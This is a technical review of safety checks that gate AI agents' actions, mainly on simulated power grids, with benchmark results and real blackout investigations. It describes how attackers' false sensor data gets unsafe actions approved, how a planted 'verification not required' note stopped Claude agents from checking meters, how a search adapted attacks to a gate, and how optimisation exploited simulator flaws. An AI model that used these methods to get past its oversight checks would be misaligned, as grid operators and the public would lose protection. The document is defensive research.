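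### Rules that hold whatever the model

Rafy's guarantee also needs a gate that no agent can bypass. An experiment with a control-room assistant shows how well software can enforce rules on a language model. Mylonas and colleagues placed a layer of ordinary code between a language model and their digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The language model chooses analysis tools and writes explanations. The layer checks and runs each request, then inserts the resulting numbers into the answer, so the language model refers to numbers only by label.

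The researchers tested four language models on 118 tasks, three times each, for a total of 1,416 runs. The tasks included ordinary questions, malformed requests, missing data, failing services and twelve kinds of attack. They then removed the layer and repeated the tasks with one of the models, for another 354 runs.

| Rule | Violations with the layer | Result without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Only tools on the approved list run | 0 of 1,416 runs | 5 runs tried to use other tools, but none ran |
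| No run exceeds its limit on steps | 0 of 1,416 | 8 of 354 runs exceeded it |
| No action with side effects runs without approval | 0 of 180 | All 45 such runs went ahead without approval |
| Every number comes from the software's results or the request | 0 of 796 | 166 of 273 answers had unsupported numbers |

The last two rules have smaller totals because they applied to fewer runs. The results are good evidence that code outside a language model can control what the model does, even when the model is mistaken or under attack. The same model broke the rules once the layer was removed, so its own good behaviour does not explain the results.

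An answer can satisfy all four rules and still be wrong. In a separate set of 590 runs with one model, the rules held every time, but the assistant chose the wrong tool or details in 11 of the 310 runs that required an analysis. It used a generation forecast when the question was about load, or simulated the neighbouring hour. Every number in those answers came from the twin, as the rule requires. Each answer listed its source, so an attentive operator could have noticed the error.

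The rules also do not test the twin itself. To reconstruct an hour of operation, the software divides the measured total demand equally among the 20 loads in the model. If two towns use 70 and 30 megawatts, the software assigns 50 to each. If the line to the larger town has a limit of 60 megawatts, it would appear to have spare capacity while actually carrying 70, and the resulting answer could still satisfy all four rules. Mylonas and colleagues rely on earlier work for the accuracy of the twin's services.

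The approval rule was also tested only on a simulation of line outages and two forecasting jobs, none of which operates equipment. A script acted as the operator and approved the proposals, including three that named one line when the task had asked for two. The experiment shows that these actions do not run without approval, but not whether a person would refuse a bad proposal. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study with human operators.

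### Checks that learn to predict consequences

Circuit theory does not help to predict the effects of deleting a file or sending an email, so developers of checks for software agents use trained models. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for agents that operate a computer. The check uses a language model to predict, in words, how each proposed action would affect the next screen and the later course of the task. The language model also lists any safety policies that the action would violate, and a rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

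The simulated check is meant to catch actions whose harm comes later. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent changes the computer's main version of the Python programming language to get a project running. The project works, but other software that depended on the old version breaks, and repairing it may require reinstalling the system.

On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with opportunities for harm, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests whether hostile text on websites can divert an agent, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. A language model judged compliance on both sets and completion on OS-Harm, so those figures partly measure how often one language model agrees with another.

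The evidence for SafePred is weaker on delayed harm, which prediction was meant to catch. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, agents without a check already complied with the safety rules 93.2% of the time. A plain safety instruction in the agent's prompt raised this to 100%, but the agents then completed only 2.3% of the tasks. SafePred's feedback may mainly help cautious agents complete more of these tasks.

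DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to summarise everything the agent has done so far, in numbers rather than words, and to predict how the proposed action would change that summary. It uses this prediction to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has been building up. It then allows, holds or blocks the action. Lin and colleagues trained the network and set its thresholds on a collection of agent runs called SafetyDrift. They tested both DreamGuard and SafePred on other runs from that collection and on three further collections.

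| Collection | Unsafe runs DreamGuard caught | Safe runs it stopped | Unsafe runs SafePred caught | Safe runs it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs in SafetyDrift, the collection it had learned from, but in only 34.8% of those in ASSE-Security. The method for setting its thresholds controls false alarms on runs like those used to set them, and the false alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift. This is another form of model mismatch. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from each new setting. In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of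 the agent's usefulness, the best combination among the checks they compared.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, SafePred stopped a larger share of safe runs than of unsafe ones on two collections. This differs sharply from Chen and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how a whole agent behaved when it received SafePred's advice and could revise its plan, and many of its runs would have been safe anyway. Lin and colleagues measured only whether SafePred recognised unsafe runs, and they were comparing it with their own product. Even so, a score of 99% on one benchmark is a poor guide to how many unsafe runs such a check will catch elsewhere.

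### Does more prediction make agents safer?

Neither paper separates the value of the predictions from the value of making an agent stop and reconsider. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave four language models the same tasks in three settings. In the first, the agent had no predictions. In the second, it could use a world model to predict an action's effects but was free to ignore the prediction. In the third, the world model checked proposed actions, and the agent had to revise any blocked ones. The same language model usually served as both agent and world model.

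On HarnessAudit, a set of office tasks with rules about tools and information, the researchers scored safety and task completion from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety: none / optional / enforced | Completion: none / optional / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
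| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Optional predictions lowered the safety score of two agents. Agents asked for a prediction in only 25–47% of tasks. They usually changed their action afterwards, but rarely from an unsafe one to a safe one. Enforced checks raised all four safety scores by 3 to 10 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. However, agents with enforced checks processed more than six times as much text per task as agents without predictions. The pattern was the same when Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and used two other models to make the predictions.

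This result did not carry over to IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. There, the enforced check raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it slightly for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra and from 28% to 21% for GLM.

The gains are uneven partly because of the quality of the forecasts. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asked whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The forecasts reached up to six actions on the office tasks and three on the household tasks. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can stay high when a model misses risky actions because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning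 is 95% accurate. Later steps are also harder to forecast because the model has to predict what the agent will do next as well as the effects of its actions.

### What survives when the prediction is corrupted

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately altered the predictions. For the Qwen agent on office tasks, replacing the explanation of a risk with unrelated text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist even when the predictions are uninformative.

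The design supports a narrower conclusion, because four of the five alterations changed or removed the explanation but kept the judgement of whether the action was risky, which the gate could still act on. These tests show that the agent may not need the reasons for a refusal to stay safe, though it completes fewer tasks without them. They do not show that a wrong judgement would be harmless. The effect also varied between agents, since three of the four alterations lowered both scores for Gemini.

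The remaining alteration made the gate treat risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. The Qwen agent's safety score rose to 90.1, while its completion score fell to 13.7. The Gemini agent had a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. An agent that can do almost nothing breaks few rules, so a check that misjudges every action can produce the best safety score in the table.

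In another test, the researchers carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and judged the actual result instead of a predicted one, which removes almost all error about the immediate effect. Compared with the ordinary enforced check, this raised the safety score by 10 points for Gemini but did not improve it for Qwen or GLM. Violations remained with all three models. The test covered only the safety rules that the researchers could check, and it covered one action at a time, while some harms depend on a series of actions.

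A household example shows how an agent can get past a check that has correctly identified a danger. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation had no switch for it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model identified the same danger but gave it a risk score of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The check allowed the action, which failed the safety test.

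### Physical simulators and learned predictors compared

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their percentages do not rank the checks. They do show how the checks differ in operation.

| | TwinGridShield | SafePred | DreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prediction | Circuit equations and grid records | A general language model and written policies | A network trained on labelled agent runs |
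| What it predicts | The flows after one action | The next screen and later effects, in words | Two risk scores |
| Time per check | 0.18 ms (median, 14 buses) | 7–19 seconds in Lin and colleagues' tests | 16–34 ms |
| Source of error shown in tests | Wrong loads and ratings | Wrong judgements of risk | Thresholds that suit one kind of task |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they could provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is at level 1. Level 3 requires models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do. Engineers can audit a DC model line by line, but it is not sound because it leaves out voltage and reactive power.

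In practice, a physical simulator's errors are easier to trace than a learned predictor's. If the gate approves an overload, an engineer can trace the mistake to a load, a rating, a switch or a known simplification, correct it, and estimate how large similar mistakes might be elsewhere, which is needed to set a safety margin. A learned predictor usually has no such list of possible causes to check, and its verdict can change even when the danger stays the same, as in the kettle example.

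A simulator can check only what its equations describe. TwinGridShield could not check whether an agent was sending a maintenance crew to the wrong substation or publishing a confidential report. Dalrymple and colleagues expect one system to combine rigorous models of its machinery with weaker models of its dealings with people. In a control room, a learned predictor might therefore screen an agent's messages while a simulator checks its switching commands. If the agent can also write to the equipment records, a message that the predictor passes as harmless could change a line's rating, and the simulator would use the new rating in its next check.

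## An experiment in which the agent and the check share false data

In November 2026, Xia published an experiment that measures how often a safety check approves an unsafe action because it uses the same evidence as the agent, and whether a few readings from another source prevent these approvals.

### Solar exports on a simulated feeder

A feeder is a set of local lines that carry power from a substation to homes and businesses. When solar panels send power back into a feeder, the voltage near them rises, so the grid operator caps how much each solar unit may export. In the experiment, someone asks for higher caps, and an agent and a gate decide whether the voltage would stay within the upper limit. That limit is 5% above the nominal voltage, or 126 volts on a 120-volt supply.

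Xia simulated the decision using two versions of the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network. The first, the true grid, determined what each action would do, and neither the agents nor the gates had access to it. The second, the operator's model, held the records that the gates used to estimate the present state and predict the next one. Xia could put errors into the readings or the records and then score every decision against the true grid. Rafy's main test, by contrast, used the gate's own model to determine which actions were unsafe.

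The 1,654 requests were deliberately difficult, since each would bring the highest voltage to within 1% of the limit, or about 1.3 volts on a 120-volt supply. A small error in the estimate can change the answer to such a request, but would make no difference to most requests further from the limit.

The estimate relied heavily on voltages and power outputs that the solar units report through a cloud service. The feeder had few other readings to check these against, so a false report could shift the estimate without producing a large residual. Customers' smart meters, which also measure voltage but send it by a separate route, served as the independent evidence.

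### What the gates approved

The basic gate, which combines the bad-data tests with an AC simulation, worked well when the data were accurate. It approved 3% of unsafe requests, none of which exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, and refused 3% of safe ones.

Xia then simulated an attacker who could alter the solar units' reports. The same gate approved 95% of 147 unsafe requests (95% confidence interval 90–97%). In a typical case, the attacker changed no reported voltage by more than about 0.5%, and the statistic in the bad-data test rose by about 1, whereas a rise of about 30 was needed to set off the alarm.

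| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false data | Safe requests refused, accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 100% | 2% |
| Simulation and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Simulation with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Simulation with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Same reports read again and compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
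| Independent meters used to recheck the claim | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recheck followed by a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The bad-data tests did help when the only false reports came from the units of the company that made the request. In that case, the gate approved 39% of unsafe requests with the tests and 97% without them, because the tests could compare the false reports with the other companies' unfalsified ones.

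### Why the recheck worked and the margins did not

Suppose the true voltage at a house is 125.4 volts and the request would raise it by 1.0 volt, to 126.4. False reports have lowered the estimate to 124.8. The simulation predicts 125.8 volts, which is under the limit of 126, so the gate approves the request.

A margin of 0.5% would lower the effective limit to about 125.4 volts and stop this request. But an attacker who knows the margin, as Xia's did, can lower the estimate a little further. The margin also blocked half of the safe requests, because all the safe requests were so close to the limit. Reading the solar units' reports a second time helped almost not at all, since the attacker could return the same false values.

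An independent meter at the house would read about 125.4 volts. One way for the gate to use that reading is to compare it with the estimate, which is 0.6 volts lower. Xia gave the meters a typical error of about 0.3%, or just under 0.4 volts, so ordinary error often produces a gap of 0.6 volts and the test raises no alarm. This is why the test still let through 58% of the unsafe requests.

The gate can instead discard the estimated voltage and repeat the safety calculation from the meter:

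meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

Here the sum is 125.4 + 1.0 = 126.4 volts, so the gate blocks the action. The false estimate no longer affects the result, although the reading is no more accurate than before.

Meter error can still cause a mistake. In this example, the request would pass if a meter read more than 0.4 volts too low, which would happen about one time in seven. Xia's gate therefore read four meters and approved a request only if all of them passed. The gate approved 19% of unsafe requests with one meter, 3% with four and 0.2% with sixteen. But it also refused more safe requests, 37% with sixteen meters compared with 11% with one, because each extra meter added another chance for an error to push a reading past the limit.

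The gate's error rate also depended on how it chose which meters to check. It approved 3.2% of unsafe requests when it chose the places where its model predicted the largest voltage rise, but 15% when it chose those with the highest estimated voltage after the action. The attacker could lower those estimates and so keep the gate from checking the places where the action would cause problems.

Most of the safe requests that the recheck refused would have ended very close to the limit. It refused 56% of the safe requests that would have ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. The overall rate of about 22% is therefore high because Xia chose hard cases, and it would be much lower for a normal day's requests. Better meters would also reduce these refusals, which fell from 36% to 9% of safe requests when Xia cut the typical meter error from 0.5% to 0.1%.

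### The same readings inside the estimator

Xia found that feeding the extra readings from the same four meters into the state estimator gave much less protection. An engineer might prefer this approach because the estimator already combines measurements of different quality.

Adding the four meters typically removed only 16% of the shift that the attacker had caused, because least squares produces a compromise between the true and false readings. The false readings are assumed to be about as accurate as the true ones, and they already fit together. In the example, the estimate would rise from 124.8 to about 124.9 volts, the simulation would predict 125.9, and the gate would still approve.

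For a fair comparison, Xia adjusted both methods on half of the cases so that each refused 10% of safe requests, then tested them on the other half. The recheck approved 8.4% of unsafe requests and the estimator approved 31.9%. Both refused between 15% and 18% of safe requests in the test, more than the intended 10%. Making the estimator's limit stricter did not bring its unsafe-approval rate below about 27%. Even with sixteen meters, the estimator approved 15% of unsafe requests, roughly the same as the recheck with one meter.

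Giving the solar units' reports very little weight in the estimator closed most of the gap, and the estimator then approved 10.4% of unsafe requests. But the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust, and distrust it on ordinary days too. The estimator did better than the recheck when only one company's reports were false. With the reduced weights, it approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests in that case, because it could draw on many readings that had not been falsified.

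### Attacks adapted to each gate

The attacker in these tests had prepared its false data for the basic simulation gate. A real attacker might learn about the new gate and adapt. Xia therefore let the attacker choose among 18 prepared attacks for each gate. The attacker knew the gate's rules and settings but not what the independent meters would read.

During development, this exposed a weakness in the recheck, which no longer used the estimated voltage but still used the predicted rise. The gate calculated that rise partly from reports the attacker could alter. On 143 new unsafe requests, the best attack on this weakness got 87% of them past the gate that combined the recheck with a trial step, and 98% past both versions of the estimator.

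Xia closed the route by requiring the gate to calculate the predicted rise from the operator's own commands, not from what the solar units report. With accurate data, the rule changed the predicted rise by at most 0.004%. Under the new rule, attacks adapted to the gate still got 20% of unsafe requests approved, compared with 11% for attacks prepared for the basic gate. Most of the approved violations were slight. The gate approved 1.7% of requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%, compared with 43% for the estimator with the four extra readings.

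These attacks are a small example of the selection effect, with the search selecting false data instead of actions. Picking the best of 18 candidates against a copy of the gate nearly doubled the unsafe-approval rate. A larger search might find something better, so 20% is not an upper limit. Xia had predicted that at least 90% of the adapted attacks would shift the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did. A gate's designer can evidently underestimate how effective a search will be, even after finding and fixing one serious weakness.

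### Wrong records and the trial step

Records can also be wrong by accident. Xia tested six kinds of error, with honest readings throughout.

| Error in the records | Unsafe approved: simulation and bad-data tests | Unsafe approved: recheck and trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Solar unit or meter listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Wrong electrical properties for a line | 24% | 10% |
| Automatic voltage control listed as on when it is off | 12% | 3% |
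| Voltage regulator's setting misreported | 14% | 1% |
| Capacitor listed as off when it is on | 0% | 0% |
| Switches listed in the wrong positions | 0% | 0% |

The largest errors were the least dangerous because they produced large residuals. But when the switch records were wrong, the simulation gate rejected every safe request, and would continue to until someone corrected the records.

The trial step can detect errors in the predicted rise. The gate carries out a quarter or a half of the request, reads the meters again and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. If the model predicts that the full request will add 1.0 volt, half of it should add 0.5, so a rise of 0.8 would show that the model is wrong. A meter that always reads slightly high or low does not affect this comparison, because its error is the same before and after the step.

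The trial step did not help against false reports. On its own, it approved 94% of unsafe requests under attack, because the feeder responded as the model predicted and only the starting voltage was wrong. The trial step was more useful than the recheck against wrong phase labels. The recheck alone approved 28% of unsafe requests, the trial step alone approved 21%, and the two together approved 12%.

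Wrong phase labels were the hardest error to deal with. Local grids usually have three live wires, called phases, and a small customer typically connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong wire for a solar unit, the gate adds the predicted rise to the wrong wire. The gate also uses those records to determine which wire each smart meter measures. The meters are independent of the solar units' reports but not of the phase records, so a wrong label causes errors in both the simulation and the recheck.

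A bigger trial step would reveal more but carry more risk, because the step is a real action on the grid. In most of the phase-label cases that still passed, the gate had tried only a quarter of the request, and the gap between actual and predicted rise was typically less than twice the meter noise. The trial step never pushed the feeder over the limit when the records were right, but it did in 0.1% of trials with wrong phase labels.

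### Three Claude models as the agent

The gate tests used no language models. Xia next gave the decisions to three models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each had tools for estimating the state, simulating an action, reading smart meters, making a trial step and submitting a decision. The tools labelled the source of their data. Each model handled 50 cases with accurate data, 50 with false reports and 50 with wrong phase labels. Some runs added a note, supposedly from the company managing the solar units, saying that verification was not required.

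For comparison, a simple script relied on the estimate and the simulation. It approved exactly the requests that the simulation gate approved, so their agreement provided no independent evidence that those requests were safe.

| Decision-maker, with no gate | Violations, false data | Violations, false data and note | Violations, wrong phase labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting script | 29 of 29 unsafe requests | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 |
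| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 |

Unlike the simulation gate, the models did not fail. Xia had expected them to, because their tools offered the same estimate and simulation. They consulted the smart meters in 89–100% of cases, found readings above the estimate, and then reduced, refused or escalated the request. A second, subtler attack also caused no violations. Across both attacks, the models made no harmful decision on 174 unsafe requests.

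The note stopped some of this checking. Haiku let two unsafe requests through unchanged without checking any meters. Sonnet checked twelve meters before wrongly approving one request, but all twelve were beside the solar units, and the simulation had predicted the largest rise elsewhere. Someone relying on the models to check the meters would have had no warning that a single sentence could stop them from doing so.

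The models were also very cautious. In safe cases with accurate data, they released only 68–76% of the requested extra export, while the trusting script with Xia's full gate behind it released 96%.

Writing the checking procedure into the models' instructions gave mixed results. Under wrong phase labels, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. When Xia applied the full gate to the models' original decisions, the gate removed seven of the eight violations in the table and added none.

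### Making the checker compulsory

Another test gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version, using it was optional. In the other, no action took effect on the grid unless the tool had approved that exact action.

| Decision-maker | Used the checker when free to choose | Violations, voluntary | Violations, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% of cases | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
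| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never checks | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Requiring the models to use the checker did not reduce their violations, and the slight increases could be due to chance. The models already used the checker nearly every time, and almost all of their violations came after it wrongly approved an action, mostly because of wrong phase labels. The checker made most of these errors after the smaller trial step. Of the 135 actions it approved after trying a quarter of the request, 44 were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 119 it approved after trying half. The cases with the smaller step may also have been harder.

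The script in the last row caused 72 violations when it could skip the check and none when the check was compulsory, though it then also released no power. A compulsory check protects against an agent that would otherwise skip it, but it doesn't correct the checker's own mistakes, which are most of the remaining problems when the agent is careful.

### How far the results reach

Xia studied one simulated feeder at single moments, and all the requests near the limit came from one part of it, which had half of the solar capacity. The simulated meters returned readings immediately, whereas real smart meters take minutes. The percentages could be quite different elsewhere. The comparison between gates should hold more widely, because it depends on how each gate uses the readings, and an estimator will average good readings with bad ones on any feeder.

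The trials with language models provide weaker evidence. They cover one family of models and at most 29 unsafe requests per condition, and the tools made an independent source easy to see. An agent without such a source could not have made the comparison that protected these models. The attackers also did not adapt to the models' checking.

Above all, the false data came from an outsider. The Claude models had no reason to want an unsafe request approved, and none of them altered a reading. The attackers in *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) were also outsiders, and their messages led teams of language models to lose a safety function of a simulated nuclear plant in 8.7–12.1% of sessions. Neither experiment covers an AI agent that looks for whatever its gate will approve.

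### Has an agent optimised against a physical gate?

No published study seems to have let an AI agent optimise its actions against a simulation-based safety check that uses a wrong model or false data, and then counted how many unsafe actions the check approved. Several studies have tested parts of this.

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which language models controlled a small simulated grid that already had overloaded lines. When the safety gate refused an action, the model could propose again, up to three times per step, so the gate's rule affected which plans the model arrived at. A gate that required a fully safe result refused every first step of a longer repair, and the grid recovered in none of 21 runs. A gate that approved any fall in the total overload led to at most 9 recoveries, but it could approve a harmful trade. For example, overloads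 of 10 and 10 on two lines might become 19 and 0.1, which lowers the total but nearly doubles the worse overload. A gate that checked every line separately led to recovery in all 21 runs.

This weakness is in the gate's definition of progress, so an agent could exploit it even with perfect data. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on rewards derived from the line-by-line check. When they then removed the gate, the model restored the grid in 84% of runs, up from 78% before training. This improvement is to be expected when the check is exact. The same simulator made the predictions and stood in for the real grid, so the gate made no prediction errors for the model to learn.

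A study of a simulated chemical plant has the same limitation. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared ways of checking a language model's responses to equipment faults, including a digital twin. They deliberately made the twin match the plant exactly so that model mismatch would not affect the comparison. Their results do show that a poor check can be worse than none. With a small model as the agent, the plant stopped in 13 of 20 scenarios without a check, in 15 when a language model judged the proposals, and in 7 with fixed rules.

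*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) examines false statements by the agents themselves. It simulates a chain of three agents that forecast demand, estimate voltages and dispatch equipment on a feeder, with errors planted in their messages. A checker compared the messages with measurements and a model of the grid. When its corrections were applied, all voltages stayed within the permitted range on the test days. But the checker mostly missed messages that were out of date but consistent with one another, the same kind of error that a frozen data feed produces. The planted errors imitated accidents, not an agent's deliberate attempt to pass the check.

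The clearest evidence that an AI-driven search finds the flaws in a physics simulator comes from a design task with no safety gate. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model write and improve solar panel designs, which a simulator scored by energy yield. The first search produced a structure about four times as efficient as a flat panel, with some panels floating in mid-air. After the researchers required the panels to connect to the ground, the search found slivers less than a millimetre across whose shadows the simulator failed to count. After they fixed this too, the best design beat a human-designed cube with the same panel area by 2.9%. The search had produced the impossible designs because they scored well, though nobody had asked for them.

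| Study | What adapted to the check | Could the check be wrong about the physical system? |
|---|---|---|
| Rafy | Nothing | Yes, wrong loads and ratings |
| Xia | An outside attacker's false data | Yes, false reports and wrong records |
| Zhou and colleagues | A language model, by resubmission and training | No |
| Brenner and colleagues | A language model's designs | Yes, but the check scored energy yield, not safety |

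Robotics has a similar gap. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, the question of how far a robot can optimise against a learned checker before the score stops tracking the task is "largely undeveloped". The survey proposes scoring the same behaviour with the checker used in training and with others that the robot has never encountered. This test would also suit a grid gate. On a simulated grid, the second score could come from a hidden true grid like Xia's, with an agent rewarded for approvals replacing the outside attacker.

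## What blackouts, equipment failures and attacks on real systems show

Investigators have documented several cases in which operators or regulators trusted a model or a test that did not match reality. None involved an AI agent, and most of the mismatches were accidental, but the cases show how a wrong model looks to the people who rely on it and how long they can take to notice the error.

### The estimator that could not solve

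On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw reliability across much of the region where the blackout began, but its state estimator and contingency analysis were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced this to two line outages missing from MISO's model and a forgotten setting.

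| Time | What happened at MISO |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator's solution has an unacceptably large mismatch, because the model shows a line in service that is out. |
| 13:00–13:07 | An analyst has corrected the record, and both tools solve. The analyst has also turned off the automatic five-minute runs, and forgets to turn them back on. |
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips. No automatic link carries its status to MISO's model. |
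| 14:40 | Staff notice that the automatic runs are off and restore them, but the estimator fails to solve. |
| 15:09 | An operator says, mistakenly, that the Ohio line is in service. An engineer keeps trying to get a solution on that assumption. |
| 15:29 | The operator phones the neighbouring grid operator, which confirms that the line is out. |
| 15:41 | Both tools solve when staff run them by hand. |
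| 16:04 | Both tools are running automatically again, about two minutes before the cascade begins. |

Because of the wrong records, the model still included the Ohio line, while the readings came from a grid without it. The two disagreed so much that the estimator could not reach a solution. MISO therefore lost its check, but the software did not report a healthy grid. Wrong switch records had a similar effect on Xia's simulated gate, which refused every safe request.

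According to the Task Force's simulations, the loss of the Ohio line had no significant effect on flows or voltages in the area where the blackout started. The loss mattered only because it helped to disable the estimator, so that an error in the line's record left the region without early warnings.

An action gate in MISO's position would have been safe only if it blocked every action for which it had no fresh estimate. If it had kept using the last good solution before the long gap, from 13:07, it would have simulated actions on a grid model that still included the Ohio line. No alarm would have sounded, because no software was comparing the old estimate with new readings. But blocking every action without a fresh estimate would also have prevented an agent from relieving an overload.

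The failure at FirstEnergy, the local utility, was closer to deception. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and there was no second alarm to report the failure. The rest of the control system kept collecting mostly valid readings and sending them to MISO and a neighbouring utility. But control-room staff relied on alarms to direct their attention, and for over an hour they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When other companies phoned with independent evidence of line trips, the staff discounted it based on their own outdated information.

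### Solar plants that did not behave like their models

An error in the description of how equipment reacts to a disturbance doesn't conflict with the readings until a disturbance happens, whereas a line missing from the records conflicts with them straight away. Many such errors concern inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. An inverter's response to a sudden change in voltage depends largely on its software and settings.

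On 9 May 2021, a component failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit. A circuit breaker cleared it within a twentieth of a second. The gas plant lost 192 megawatts of output. Solar plants up to 200 miles away then cut their output by 1,112 megawatts and wind plants by 36, although the fault had disconnected none of them. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a joint report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional body Texas RE, attributes these losses to the plants' own controls and protection.

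The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had simulated faults of this type in several studies, and none had predicted the loss. This is close to an unsafe approval, because planners had tested the event in a trusted model and found no such problem.

NERC and Texas RE list nine reasons solar plants tripped in this and earlier disturbances. The simulations that planners normally use can accurately represent only one of the nine. A more detailed simulation, which follows the voltage waveform, can represent eight. ERCOT had detailed models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants, but its quality tests had not shown that several of them would trip. The models apparently left out protection limits that the manufacturers had hard-coded into the inverters. Many of these models predated ERCOT's stricter requirements, so nobody had tested them thoroughly.

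Leaving a protective limit out of a simulation always biases the check toward approval. The simulated plant stays connected through a disturbance that would disconnect the real one, so the simulated grid is sturdier than the real grid. If many plants use the same make of inverter, the error affects all of them at once. Rafy's overstated line ratings also biased the check toward approval and affected many lines at once.

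The report also describes a form of Goodhart's law, in which plant owners met a reliability standard without achieving its purpose. The standard required them to document that their protection settings lay outside a "no trip zone", a range of voltages and frequencies in which a plant should stay connected. Plants with the right documents continued to trip inside the zone. The investigators write that regulators had these plants "audited on their documentation, not on their performance". Several owners had chosen settings to comply with the standard and could not say what equipment the settings protected, though they apparently did not intend to deceive anyone.

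A larger disturbance followed near Odessa on 4 June 2022. NERC's investigation put the total loss at 2,555 megawatts, including 1,711 from solar plants. By May 2025, NERC had analysed events since 2016 with unexpected losses totalling more than 15,000 megawatts. *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), a NERC alert to the industry, states that planning studies had not predicted the major events and that NERC's own later studies could not reproduce them. The failure to reproduce them is more serious for a gate's designer, because engineers who cannot reproduce an event even in hindsight have no reliable figure on which to base a safety margin.

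Part of the trouble was poor record-keeping. NERC asked plant owners for basic data such as equipment models, software versions and protection settings, and many did not have them readily available. So few replied to one request that NERC extended the deadline by two months, according to its *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report*. In the 2025 alert, NERC also tells owners to check that a software update has not reset a plant's controls to factory defaults. Such a reset would immediately make an accurate model wrong without changing the plant's readings during normal operation.

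There are signs of improvement. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Texas disturbances of this type stayed below 500 megawatts in 2025. NERC sent new standards on verifying generator models and validating system models to the federal regulator in November 2025, and ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) lists them as still under review in February 2026.

Other countries have had worse outcomes. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes the 2023 blackout in Brazil, which began when a relay problem tripped a single 500-kilovolt line. Nearby lines then tripped too, and about 30 million people lost power. The grid operator's models did not represent inverters accurately, so its staff did not know how much risk they were taking. After a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner sent people door to door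 to collect event logs from thousands of solar inverters and used them to correct its models.

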